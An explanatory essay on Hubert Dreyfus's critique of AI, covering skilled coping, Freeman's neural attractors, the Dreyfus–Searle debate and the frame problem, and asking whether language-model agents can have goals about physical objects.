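# Dreyfus's argument from skilled coping and relevance, and whether AI agents can have goals about physical things

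## Dreyfus's argument and the claim about AI goals

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and a lifelong critic of artificial intelligence research. He argued that intelligent action rests on a background of bodily skills, familiarity and shared practices that people rely on, without stating them, whenever something makes sense to them. He held that nobody can write this background down as rules, and the AI of the 1960s consisted of rules. AI has since become far more capable by other means. Dreyfus's work still suggests a question he never quite asked, which is whether a machine that lacks this background can have goals about physical things.

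Suppose a woman tells her household robot to put a particular white mug, the one her brother made, on the kitchen shelf. The AI agent that controls the robot finds the mug in the camera image, sends commands to the arm, checks a new image and reports that it has finished. The mug is now on the shelf. Was anything the agent did directed at that mug? The fact that the mug moved suggests that it was. But one could also say that the agent dealt only with text and pixels, and that the mug was involved because engineers had made the text and pixels correspond to physical objects.

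### Symbolic programs and language-model agents

The answer may depend on what sort of program the agent is. Symbolic AI, the approach Dreyfus attacked, stores facts as sentence-like symbols and acts by applying explicit rules to them. A symbolic program for the kitchen would hold an entry such as ON(MUG-1, TABLE), a target entry ON(MUG-1, SHELF), and rules for what each movement of the arm changes. It would then search for a series of movements that leads from the first entry to the second. These entries are representations, which are states inside a system that stand for something else and that the system uses in its place. Representations can be wrong. For example, if the cat knocks the mug to the floor, ON(MUG-1, TABLE) stays in memory until something updates it.

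Engineers instead train a language model, such as ChatGPT, on an enormous quantity of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Training gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside the program to improve its predictions. Programmers don't enter facts about mugs or rules for lifting them. Hubert Dreyfus and his younger brother Stuart described two rival early schools of AI. One manipulated symbols, used logic and took problem solving as its model of intelligence. The other simulated the interactions of neurons, used statistics and took learning as its model. Language models came later, in the tradition of the second school.

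A language-model agent is a language model that a surrounding program runs in a loop until a task ends. At each turn, the model reads the latest results, chooses an action and calls a tool, such as a web search or a robot arm. In the kitchen, the model receives the woman's instruction and a camera image, and produces a command to move the gripper. The arm moves, and the model receives a new image. The instruction stays in the model's input throughout, so the agent has a represented goal, meaning an explicit description of the state to be reached. People can accept this and still dispute what the goal is about.

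### When a goal is about the mug

Here, a goal is about a physical thing when success depends on the thing itself and not on a description or sensor reading of it. Suppose the brother made two mugs that look exactly alike, and a visitor swaps them while the camera is off. The agent then shelves the wrong one. Every camera image looks as it would with the right mug, and the task is logged as a success. The agent has failed if its goal was about the woman's own mug, but it has succeeded if its goal was a camera image of a white mug on a shelf. It could also have achieved the image goal by taping a photograph of that scene over the lens.

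However, being fooled does not prove that an agent's goal was about the image. The woman could fall for the same swap, and her goal would still have been about her own mug, because on learning of the trick she would think she had failed and look for the right one. So an agent can meet the definition and still make mistakes. The definition depends on what would count as reaching the goal, which is hard to tell from an agent's behaviour because the mug and its image ordinarily match.

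### Dreyfus and the chess story

Dreyfus came from Terre Haute, Indiana, and taught at Berkeley for almost half a century. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*, he acquired his passion for the German philosopher Martin Heidegger at Harvard. He took from Heidegger the idea that practical engagement with the world comes before conceptual understanding, and he later drew increasingly on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, the French philosopher of perception and the body. In the early 1960s he was teaching at MIT, a centre of AI research. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, recruited him through Stuart, who worked there, to evaluate its AI programme. He wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report whose title compares AI researchers to alchemists who got quicksilver out of what looked like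 dirt and then spent centuries failing to get gold out of lead. He expanded the critique into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), reissued with a new introduction as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992). In a late essay, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he concluded that researchers who had accepted much of his criticism and tried to build machines in Heidegger's spirit had also fallen short.

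Dreyfus lost a chess game in 1967 to MacHACK, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Many people know him only for that defeat and for supposedly having said that computers would never play good chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, show that this prediction is a distortion of what he said. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In response, Dreyfus cited the actual record of the program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, which lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. By 1997 a news magazine had turned this one game into a claim by Dreyfus that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old.

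Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could yet play even amateur chess was misread in a similar way. In a note to *What Computers Can't Do*, he protested that he had simply reported the state of the art in 1965. Martin and Williams recount that weeks before Dreyfus died, the philosopher Daniel Dennett was still telling the BBC that Dreyfus had ruled out good computer chess because computers "can't have intuition".

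Dreyfus later made his position on chess sound somewhat better than it was. On television in 1997, the day after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, he said he had always regarded chess as a formal game that computers could in principle play at championship level. The RAND report does grant that a computer can always solve a problem whose data and rules are explicit, and those of chess are. But the same report lists chess among the "uncomputable games". Martin and Williams work out why by considering three ways a machine might choose its moves. It might trace every possible line of play, but the mathematician Claude Shannon had put the number of possible games at 10<sup>120</sup> or more. It might use a shortcut, as in the matchstick game nim, where a short calculation on the rows gives a winning move without looking ahead, but Dreyfus assumed that chess has no such shortcut.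 Or it might look ahead only along promising moves, chosen by heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "do not give up a queen for a pawn".

Dreyfus doubted this last method. Heuristics have exceptions, and he thought that an expert's sense of when to break them does not consist of rules that a programmer could copy. He wrote that as a program refined its judgments of danger and advantage, those judgments would increasingly depend on one another, until the program ran in a circle. He was too pessimistic in expecting the methods then available to stall, but he never said that computers could not play good chess.

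How Deep Blue won matters for the rest of Dreyfus's argument. It searched ahead as Shannon had proposed, but it also held 700,000 recorded grandmaster games, and when a position had come up before, it gave extra weight to moves that had done well. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus overlooked this option, in which the machine gets the players' skill from records of their play and no one has to state the skill as rules. They also call the store of games an early "large language model". That comparison is loose, because a table of past positions doesn't help with a position nobody has played, whereas a language model can respond to sentences that weren't in its training text. But Martin and Williams are right that people can pass know-how to a machine without first putting it into words.

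### Three claims

Several claims that Dreyfus held or might have held are easy to confuse, and an argument against one may not count against the others.

The *formalization claim* is that no set of explicit rules and facts can capture the background. Dreyfus argued for this directly and at length. In *What Computers Can't Do* he sorted intelligent activity into four kinds. The first two, rote association and simple formal tasks such as tic-tac-toe, suit computers. The third, which includes chess and go, is also formal but has too many possibilities to enumerate. The fourth covers riddles, translation between natural languages and the recognition of distorted patterns, where meaning depends on a situation that nobody has spelled out. His table lists the type of program that fits each kind, and the entry for the fourth is "None". His chief reason was the relevance problem. Anything a system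 knows might matter in a given situation, and rules for picking out what matters seem to require further rules.

The *competence claim* is that machines without a human-like background cannot act well in open-ended situations. Dreyfus also argued for this, in narrower and broader forms. In the chapter on the body in *What Computers Can't Do*, he wrote that embodied people can perform tasks "beyond the capacities of any heuristically programmed robot". That wording leaves room for a robot that learns its skills, and at the end of the book he considered a computer that starts like a child and learns, though he had little hope for it. Elsewhere he wrote, less carefully, that as far as one can tell from the human case, a machine that could use a natural language would have to have a body. Language models use natural language fluently without bodies, so he was wrong on that point. We need other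 evidence to settle whether the competence claim holds for judging what matters in an unfamiliar situation, or for handling objects.

Dreyfus needs a further premise to get from the formalization claim to the competence claim: that a machine could come to act as people with the background do only through explicit rules. This was close to true of the programs of 1965. Deep Blue's stored games were a small exception, and a language model's training is a very large one. Someone can therefore accept everything Dreyfus wrote about rules and still expect machines to become highly competent.

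The *goal claim* is that machines without such a background cannot have goals about physical objects. It is a reconstruction based on what Dreyfus said about needs and significance, not a thesis he defended. In the 1965 report he explicitly set aside whether robots could fall in love or be conscious, and asked only how far a programmer could get a digital computer to show simple intelligent behaviour.

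In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that goals depend on needs, and that people often discover what they needed only when something relieves their unease. In *What Computers Can't Do* he took up a contrast from the pattern-recognition researcher Satosi Watanabe: "a man has values while a machine has objectives". Dreyfus disliked the word "values" because he thought it made a person's concerns sound like one more property of objects, but he kept the contrast. He argued that a person's interest in a goal shapes what they notice from moment to moment, whereas a machine has to check a table of objectives at set intervals, and the table bears "only an arbitrary relation to the alternatives before the machine". By 2007 he was saying that things could be significant for a machine only if its program included a model of a body very much like ours, with needs, desires, pleasures, pains and a cultural background.

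The first premise of the reconstructed argument is that a thing can be part of an agent's goals only if it matters to the agent. The second is that things matter to an agent because of its needs and its practised ways of meeting them. The third is that a language-model agent has no needs. The conclusion is that the mug is not part of the agent's goals, whatever its instructions are.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Dreyfus did not supply. He used significance to explain how people act intelligently, not to settle what a goal is about. He also quoted Watanabe, who grants that once someone sets the objective, "the machine can pursue it just as the man can". And in Dreyfus's account of absorbed coping, skilled activity that responds directly to a situation without deliberation, people at their most skilled act without any represented goal. Anyone who uses his work to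 defend the claim about AI goals therefore has to explain what it is to have a goal.

Competence also doesn't determine whether an agent has a goal about a physical thing. A toddler who reaches for a mug and drops it has a goal about the mug despite having little skill. If the claim about AI goals is true, a robot could shelve the right mug a thousand times in a row without having any goal about it.

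Some writers argue that fears of catastrophic AI are exaggerated because AI systems cannot have goals about the physical world, and so have no reason to take control of any part of it. This argument depends on the claim about goals, and it also assumes that an AI system would need such goals to do great harm.

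## How skilled action works without rules or a represented goal

Dreyfus held that people find their way about without applying rules to facts. His account of how they do it starts from the experience of using familiar things, as Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty described it, and ends with a theory of the brain. It concerns goals as much as rules, because he thought absorbed coping needs no represented goal.

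### Using things and looking at them

When the woman in the kitchen makes tea, the mug is something to drink from, and she barely notices it. Heidegger called things encountered in use ready-to-hand. If she holds the mug up to the light and studies its glaze, it becomes present-at-hand, an object with properties. Heidegger thought that people normally find things already in use, and arrive at bare objects only by stepping back from what they were doing. He rejected the view, which he found in Descartes, that objects with properties come first and the mind then attaches uses to them.

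Symbolic AI researchers agreed with Descartes. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, expected that a few million facts about objects and their functions would give a machine common sense. Dreyfus objected that the fact "a hammer is for hammering" leaves out the nails and other tools, what someone is building, and the skill of using a hammer.

Heidegger called such connections involvements. The philosopher Michael Wheeler illustrates them from his own desk in *Cognition in Context* (2008). He is working with a computer, in his office, in order to write a paper, as a step towards an analysis of the frame problem, for the sake of being an academic. Being an academic is how he understands himself rather than a task to finish, and his tasks make sense because of it. The computer is also used for games, which connects it to negotiations with his son about how long he may play them, to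 being a good parent, and to football training on Saturday mornings. A list of all these connections would be enormous, with no obvious place to stop. Dreyfus's stronger objection was that a system with such a list would still have to pick out the entries that matter at the moment, which is the relevance problem.

Wheeler uses a punctured tyre as an example of equipment failing. The driver sees the tyre as the cause of her interrupted journey, not as a lump of rubber with a certain mass, and has to think about what to do. Dreyfus accepted that people plan and deliberate, but he held that they do so when coping is blocked, and that even then they rely on coping that continues. The driver may have to work out how to change the wheel, but not how to kneel. This understates how often people deliberate, since they also plan holidays when nothing has gone wrong. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's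 Background Knowledge* (2025) cites a related complaint from the philosopher Justin White, who thinks Dreyfus undervalued the part deliberation plays in refining and extending skills.

For years Dreyfus took "ready-to-hand" to name a class of things, such as hammers and doors. By 2007 he thought this was a mistake. He quoted a 1925 lecture course in which Heidegger lists what people are first given as "for writing", "for going in and out", "for illuminating" and "for sitting", with no objects on the list. On this reading, a hammer in a drawer is not ready-to-hand, and someone who walks out of a familiar room doesn't experience the door as a door. An observer can truthfully report that she used it, but as far as she was concerned she was just going out. This makes it harder to explain goals about objects by appeal to absorbed coping, because the absorbed person isn't experiencing objects.

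### Being drawn to act

According to Dreyfus, a skilled person experiences a solicitation, a situation's felt pull to act in a certain way. In his example, a teacher who knows her classroom ignores most of what is in it, including the chalk dust in the corners and the chalk marks on the desks, but attends to the chalk marks on the blackboard. If the room gets too warm, she feels drawn to open the windows without first registering the temperature, recalling that windows let in air and concluding that she should open one. She also takes for granted that what she writes on the board has no effect on the windows, even if she writes "open windows".

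The teacher's familiarity with the room also limits what she has to check. When something changes, she responds only if that sort of change has mattered before. She then treats everything else as unchanged, except the few things her experience suggests may also have changed.

This is a convincing description of what teaching in a familiar room is like, but the teacher's brain could still be drawing rapid inferences she never notices. To make his case, Dreyfus also had to explain how a person could come to respond this way without stored rules, and what in the brain might produce the pull.

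### How practice changes what people see

In *Intelligence without representation* (2002), Dreyfus describes an adult learning to drive, using a five-stage account of skill he had developed with his brother Stuart. The novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognize, such as shifting to second gear when the speedometer shows ten miles an hour. The advanced beginner also goes by the sound of the engine, which a few examples teach better than words. The competent driver notices so much that he has to choose a plan and ignore whatever doesn't bear on it. No list gives the right plan for every situation, so he feels responsible for the outcome and is shaken if the car starts to skid. The proficient driver sees at once that he is approaching a wet bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. The expert slows down by the right amount, generally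 without being aware of it.

Dreyfus thought learners make this progress only if they care how things turn out. Good and bad experiences then strengthen some responses and inhibit others, and the ability to tell situations apart gradually replaces the rules. He cited an estimate that a chess master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position. He noted that excellent players can move every five to ten seconds without playing much worse, which he thought left hardly any time for analysis.

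The five stages don't fit every skill. *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge* objects that people also learn by watching, as a pianist may learn from another pianist, without starting from rules that ignore the context. Dreyfus himself had already said that people learn many skills in childhood by imitation or trial and error, and that he chose adult instruction to make the stages as clear as possible. An expert who never had any rules would suit his wider argument better than one who had discarded them.

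Merleau-Ponty called the loop between experience and perception the intentional arc. What people have learned changes how a situation looks to them, they respond to how it looks, and the result changes how the next situation looks. At each corner, people who have lived in a city for years see familiar streets, one of which looks like the way home, without having to add remembered facts to what they see.

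Dreyfus found a physical model of this loop in artificial neural networks, which consist of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections until given inputs produce the right outputs. The trained network then responds to new inputs based on its training, without looking up past cases. So Dreyfus could reject symbolic AI and still accept that a machine might acquire something like know-how. His remaining doubt about neural networks was that they had no bodies.

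### Moving towards a better grip

Dreyfus used Merleau-Ponty's notion of maximal grip to explain how someone could learn from results without a represented goal, even though telling a good result from a bad one seems to require some idea of the result she wanted. Maximal grip is the body's tendency to bring a situation closer to an optimum that the person need not know. Visitors to an art gallery, for example, feel a slight tension when they stand too near a picture or too far away, and they move to reduce it. They end up at a distance from which they can take in both the whole picture and its parts, without having thought about it or worked it out beforehand.

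Dreyfus's main example is a tennis stroke. A beginner may try to follow a rule, such as keeping the racket perpendicular to the court. An expert who is playing well feels her arm go up and the racket move into place, as if to complete a pattern formed by the court, the running opponent and the approaching ball. She couldn't say what angle the racket makes with the court. She can only sense whether she is getting closer to or further from the best position. Practice has fitted her swing to the situation more finely than the beginner's rule could.

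Dreyfus borrowed Merleau-Ponty's comparison with a soap bubble to show that a process can reach an end state without representing it. The bubble starts as a misshapen film. Each bit of soap responds to the forces around it, and the whole film becomes a sphere although nothing in it describes a sphere. The example proves this limited point, but it leaves out whatever makes a player's stroke an attempt. A player who hits the ball into the net has failed at something, which isn't true of a bubble that bursts.

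Dreyfus himself raised another difficulty. In the children's game of "hot" and "cold", the searcher doesn't know where the object is hidden, but the player giving the clues does. If a tennis player's body gets similar clues, it seems that some part of her brain must represent the goal. Dreyfus turned to neuroscience to explain how the clues could arise without such a representation.

### Freeman's rabbits

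The neuroscientist Walter Freeman spent years studying smell, vision, touch and hearing in alert, moving rabbits. Dreyfus the most used Freeman's best-known work, which is on the olfactory bulb, the brain region that receives signals from the nose.

On Freeman's model, a hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. The better the food satisfies its need, the more the connections strengthen between neurons that were active together. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, a burst of activity spreads across the whole olfactory bulb and moves towards one of several stable patterns, called attractors. One can picture the bulb's possible states as a hilly landscape with attractors at the bottoms of the valleys, and its present state as a ball rolling over that landscape. Past experience has shaped the valleys, so the smell determines only where the ball starts.

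When the ball rolls into a valley, the rabbit becomes ready to act, for instance to eat the carrot or to carry it off. The original smell signal is no longer needed, so the brain needn't turn it into a description of the situation and reason from that. If the action goes worse than expected, the brain's activity jumps to another attractor. If the rabbit gets what it was seeking, feedback resets the olfactory bulb's sensitivity and the cycle begins again.

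Dreyfus proposed a way to do without the player who knows where the object is. A ball rolls downhill because of the slope where it is, without representing the bottom. In the same way, the shape of the landscape around the brain's present state can guide movement towards an optimum that the brain doesn't represent.

Learning also changes the landscape as a whole. Freeman reported that when a rabbit learns to respond to a new odour, the patterns for all the other odours shift too. He contrasted this with computer memory, where each item has its own address and adding an item leaves the others unchanged. An artificial neural network is closer to the rabbit in this respect, because it uses the same connections for many inputs.

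This account combines Freeman's measurements with conjecture. From recordings of electrical activity, he concluded that every neuron in the olfactory bulb takes part in each perception of a smell, and that the patterns of activity correspond more closely to what the smell means to the animal than to the smell itself. The landscape is a mathematical model of this activity, which Freeman also programmed on a computer. Dreyfus acknowledged in a note that Freeman did not claim to know in detail how strengthened connections turn into an attractor.

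The link to experience is even more speculative. Dreyfus wrote that the rabbit "presumably" senses its brain's movement towards a low-energy state as a tension, and that the same holds for a tennis player. Recordings from a rabbit's brain can't show what the rabbit feels, and Dreyfus relies on analogy to get from a rabbit's sense of smell to a person's backhand.

Dreyfus also conceded that one could call an attractor a representation "in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. That leaves some room for Wheeler's view that skilled coping can involve representations, provided they are closely tied to action.

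In 2007 Dreyfus hoped that Freeman's model might become the new paradigm for cognitive science. The AI systems that have since become capable came from a different line of work, which does not simulate the dynamics of an olfactory bulb. Their success shows that machines can become competent at many things without the mechanism Dreyfus thought most promising, though Freeman may still be right about rabbits.

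### Expecting a reward without picturing the goal

Freeman said the rabbit's brain has expectations. Dreyfus suspected that this described experience poorly and had led to doubtful neuroscience. In a footnote to *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, he proposed supplementing Freeman's model with actor-critic temporal-difference learning, a machine learning method.

The attractor settles that the rabbit is going to eat the carrot, but not how it should cross the ground to get there. In an actor-critic system, one part, the actor, chooses the movements, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come. Both learn slowly from repeated attempts. After each step, the system compares the critic's earlier estimate with how things now stand. Dreyfus explained the method in words. The usual formula for the error is:

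δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the situation before the step and s′ the situation after it. V is the critic's estimate of future reward from a given situation, and r is any reward received during the step. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less than immediate ones.

Suppose the rabbit is hopping towards a carrot and V(s) is 0.5. The next hop brings it to a wire fence with the carrot on the other side, and the estimate falls to 0.2. The rabbit hasn't eaten anything, so r is 0. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.5, which is −0.32. The error is negative because the hop turned out worse than the critic had predicted. Learning then lowers the estimate for the earlier situation and makes the actor less likely to choose that hop there again.

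If the path had been clear, the estimate would have risen as the rabbit got closer. An estimate of about 0.56 would have made the error zero, because 0.9 × 0.56 is roughly 0.5. In another note, Dreyfus compares skilled action that is going well to a plane guided by a radio beacon that gives no signal while the plane stays on course. A temporal-difference error is similar in that it stays near zero while events match the estimates.

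Dreyfus also used a sudden fall in expected reward to explain how the rabbit changes its approach when the carrot turns out to be inaccessible. The fall prompts the olfactory bulb to switch to another attractor, and the rabbit tries a different learned action, such as dragging the carrot. He wrote that this need not involve any "expectation of a goal state" at any point.

He was right about that. The values 0.5 and 0.2 are single numbers, and neither describes a carrot or a rabbit eating one. But the critic still makes predictions, and something still has to determine what counts as a reward. Hunger and its relief do this in the rabbit, while in an artificial system, as Dreyfus had noted in 2002, the researcher defines success. Actor-critic learning is also a computer technique, so if it can produce skilled movement without a represented goal, a machine can act without one too, though he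 didn't draw this consequence from the footnote.

### Searle's objection

John Searle and Dreyfus both taught philosophy at Berkeley and ran seminars together. Searle held that every action has conditions of satisfaction, meaning what has to happen for the action to succeed. He also held that an action involves an intention that causes the movement. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield could make patients' bodies move by stimulating the motor cortex, but those movements were not the patients' actions. Searle thought this was because the patients had no intention causing them.

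Dreyfus accepted that actions have conditions of satisfaction, if that means only that they can succeed or fail, but he denied that the agent must have those conditions in mind. He argued that a tennis player absorbed in a game feels the situation draw the stroke out of her, rather than an intention moving her arm. She still differs from Penfield's patients, whose limbs moved when he electrically stimulated their brains, because she could stop if she wanted to.

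Searle, in *The Phenomenological Illusion* (2005), replied that Dreyfus had confused how an action feels with its logical structure. Walking to the door absent-mindedly feels different from concentrating on doing so, but Searle argued that in both cases the person succeeds only if an intention causes the bodily movement. Dreyfus preferred to say that skilled action has "conditions of improvement", since a player can sense that her stroke is getting better without knowing what a perfect one would be. Searle answered that she can also fail to improve it, so conditions of improvement are one kind of condition of satisfaction. He used "representation" for anything that sets such a condition, whether or not the person has a sentence or picture in her head, so skilled action involves representation by his definition.

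They also disagreed about whether people in a lift intend to move to a comfortable distance from each other. Dreyfus said they have no such intention. Searle agreed that they don't plan the movement and may not even notice it, but he still thought it was clearly intentional, and quite unlike the contractions of the gut.

In *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, Masís recounts an earlier exchange in which Searle pointed out that Dreyfus must have had beliefs, desires and intentions when he wrote his criticisms. Dreyfus replied that Searle was describing effortful, thoughtful action, such as writing or lecturing about philosophy, and was leaving out sport and finding one's way around. The reply is fair as a point about experience, but it doesn't answer Searle's claim that effortless and effortful actions have the same logical structure.

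*Closing the Gap* (Kelly 2005) suggests that Searle and Dreyfus may really disagree about the conditions of satisfaction, though part of that disagreement is about words. A tennis stroke can succeed or fail, as Searle said, and the player can make it without consulting a description of success, as Dreyfus said. Searle also agreed that a skier needn't know in advance what a perfect turn will feel like. They still disagree about whether an intention causes the skilled movement. The player's experience can't settle this, because she might not notice the intention. Searle's definition of representation can't settle it either, because it leaves open what mechanism moves her arm.

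Dreyfus may also have claimed more than his argument needed. According to *A Critical Analysis of Dreyfus's Background Knowledge*, he accepted that hammering in a nail has conditions of satisfaction, and denied them only to the more basic familiarity with the world, or background, that makes hammering possible. Masís agrees that this familiarity comes before explicit knowledge, but complains that Dreyfus made it mysterious by describing it as a "field of forces" that nobody can make explicit. Masís points out that Heidegger had analysed its structure at length. The complaint matters here because if nothing informative could be said about the background, nobody could check whether a machine lacks it.

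### A body with needs

Freeman's rabbit can fail because it is hungry, whereas the soap bubble can't because nothing depends on its becoming a sphere. The rabbit's needs determine which outcomes strengthen its neural connections, and so shape everything it learns. This is why Dreyfus ended his 2007 essay by asking for a model of a human-like body, with its needs and culture, as well as a model of the brain.

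Dreyfus had given a more detailed argument in 2002. Any two things are alike in indefinitely many ways, so a network that has learned from examples may group new cases differently from how its trainer intended. The trainer may call this a failure to generalize, but we could equally say the network has used a different similarity all along. People largely agree about which similarities count, and Dreyfus thought their bodies explained this. Their brains share a built-in perceptual structure. Their bodies also lead them to meet things in a similar order, so that everyone notices early and often what is within reach. They also find similar outcomes satisfying.

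A network without a body has no front or back, no preferred way of moving and no emotional response to success or failure. Dreyfus thought the odds were overwhelming that such a network would miss the similarities people see and would look "hopelessly stupid" to us. Language models don't look hopelessly stupid, probably because they learn from text written by people who had already sorted the world by those similarities. The models can pick up much of this sorting without a body. Some of Dreyfus's critics had already argued that he gave the body too large a role. One of them, Harry Collins, emphasizes socialization rather than bodily coping.

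Dreyfus's demand for a human-like body is also stronger than his own example supports. He said he was discussing the kind of significance that people share with animals, and carrots matter to a rabbit even though it has neither a human body nor a human culture. So his account may imply that a machine needs a body and a culture like ours only if things are to matter to it in the way they matter to people. For things to matter to it at all, it would seem enough for it to have some kind of needs and ways of meeting them. Dreyfus thought that computers containing detailed models of human bodies and brains "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world", but a machine with needs as simple as a rabbit's would be a much smaller undertaking.

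## The frame problem and the regress of contexts

A household robot lacks a rabbit's hunger and a teacher's familiarity with her classroom, so if it uses symbolic AI, it has to determine what matters from facts and rules. Dreyfus thought this could not work. Philosophers usually discuss his argument under the name "frame problem", which they took from a narrower technical problem that AI researchers had found independently and have since largely solved.

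The logical frame problem is the technical difficulty of stating in logic what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969. They were trying to prove from axioms that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. The proof failed because the axioms didn't guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number, so McCarthy and Hayes had to add that as an assumption.

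### Painting, moving and 49,700 axioms

Murray Shanahan gives a simpler example in *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A programmer writes one rule for painting and one for moving:

Paint(x, c) makes Colour(x, c) true

Move(x, p) makes Position(x, p) true

Object A is red and stands in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the rules for painting and moving. The rule for moving doesn't mention colour, so it is consistent with A turning green when moved. The programmer can fix this by adding two frame axioms, which state what an action does not change: moving an object doesn't change its colour, and painting an object doesn't change its position.

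The number of extra axioms grows quickly as actions and properties are added. Suppose a robot has 100 possible actions and its program keeps track of 500 properties. That makes 50,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes three properties, 300 of the pairs are changes, and the programmer has to write frame axioms for the other 49,700. In *Actions*, a set of teaching slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of frame axioms at about twice the number of pairs, because a property that stays true and a property that stays false need separate axioms.

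The obvious remedy is a single rule that everything stays as it was unless something changes it. Classical logic can't express this rule, because it never lets a new premise remove an old conclusion. If the robot has concluded that moving A leaves it blue, and then learns that it moved A into a pot of red paint, it can't withdraw the conclusion and is left with a contradiction.

Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy proposed one that favours accounts of events with as few abnormal changes as possible. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz describes how two researchers at Yale found a counterexample. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits a while and shoots at Fred. Fred should die, but McCarthy's method also allows an account in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and Fred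 survives. This account replaces one abnormal change, Fred's death, with another, so it has no more abnormal changes and the method doesn't rule it out.

### One axiom per property

In 1991 the logician Raymond Reiter published what the title of his paper called "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". Reiter's idea was to write one axiom for each property, listing everything that can make the property true or false. Logicians call this a successor-state axiom, and in Brachman and Levesque's notation its general form is:

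F(x, do(a, s)) ≡ P(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬N(x, a, s)]

Here, s is a situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in s. F(x, s) means that x has property F in situation s. P holds when the action makes F true of x, and N holds when it makes F false of x. In words, a thing has the property after an action if and only if either the action gave it the property, or it already had the property and the action didn't take it away.

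For the painted object, this means that A is blue after an action if and only if the action was painting it blue, or A was already blue and the action wasn't painting it some other colour. Moving A to the garden isn't painting it, so A stays blue. The same axiom determines A's colour after the robot opens a door or answers the telephone, so nobody has to write a frame axiom for either action. In Brachman and Levesque's own example, a thing is broken after an action if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, if the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or if it was already broken and the action wasn't repairing it.

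The robot with 100 actions and 500 properties now needs 500 successor-state axioms, 100 axioms for when each action is possible, and routine statements that actions with different names are different actions. The total is far below 49,700. The successor-state axioms needn't be long either, because the length of each depends on how many actions affect its property, and 300 changes across 500 properties average less than one action per property.

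This version works only where an action has a definite outcome, so it doesn't cover a coin toss. Other researchers have extended the logic to actions with uncertain or indirect effects. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher 1999) separates the work of computing what stays the same from the work of writing it down. Thielscher's example is a nephew who murders his aunt by putting poisoned milk in her tea. To prove that the tea killed her, a program has to establish that she was still alive when she drank it, by carrying that fact forward from before the nephew mixed the milk in. With successor-state axioms, the program does this separately for every fact it needs and every step in the story. Thielscher's own method updates the description of the whole situation at once. Shanahan judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved", and there is no good reason to disagree.

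The solution assumes that the programmer has listed every action that can change each property, an assumption that matters more to Dreyfus than to logicians. The computer scientist Schubert, who favours axioms of this kind, grants that a richer world may force the programmer to revise them. In a simple world, a wall changes colour only if someone paints or papers it, but in a more complex one, someone may also spray, tile or panel it, or it may decay. A programmer who writes the axiom has already decided what can affect the wall's colour. That is ordinary engineering for a warehouse robot with a dozen actions, but Dreyfus was asking about situations for which nobody has made the list.

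### The spoon in the cup

Shanahan imagines a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard. Its memory holds sentences about the cup's location, the teapot's colour, the room's temperature, the date and much else. Once the robot grips the cup, the sentence about the cup's location is out of date, while the sentences about the teapot and the temperature are still true. But if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

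Most symbolic programs used what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, updating the facts that an action directly concerned and leaving the rest alone. A robot using this strategy revises its beliefs about the cup and the cupboard but not its beliefs about spoons. Its programmer could add a rule that the contents of a container move with it. A recipe card that falls over because it was leaning against the cup needs another rule. Each rule is easy to write once somebody has thought of the case.

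What the robot should notice also depends on what it is doing. It matters that the cup can now be filled if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. So a programmer can't just attach a list of important consequences to picking up a cup. This is the relevance problem again, because anything the robot knows might matter.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that literally any fact could be relevant to an everyday belief, just as no fact can be ruled out in advance as evidence for or against a scientific theory. He described the relevance problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", seen from an engineer's point of view. Faster retrieval doesn't solve it. Shanahan points out that a search engine can find every page containing both "banana" and "mandolin" in a fraction of a second, but this doesn't explain how a system would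 work out that it should look up bananas and mandolins.

Fodor also attacked the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so when he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. The example shows that the assumption works only for well-chosen properties. Reiter's method could handle fridgeons with one axiom, but no sensible programmer would include them. The programmer of the robot with 500 properties had likewise used human judgment about what is worth tracking before writing any axioms.

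Dreyfus's example was a bet on a horse race. A bettor can usually make do with the horse's age, its past performance, its jockey and the competition. Occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Experienced bettors can see that such a fact matters when they come across it. In 2007 Dreyfus wrote that "such an ability seems magical", because there is no limit to what might bear on what. Fodor had reached a similar impasse in 1983, when he wrote that if "a Dreyfus, for example" asked why anyone should expect a digital computer to simulate this kind of thinking, "the answering silence would be deafening".

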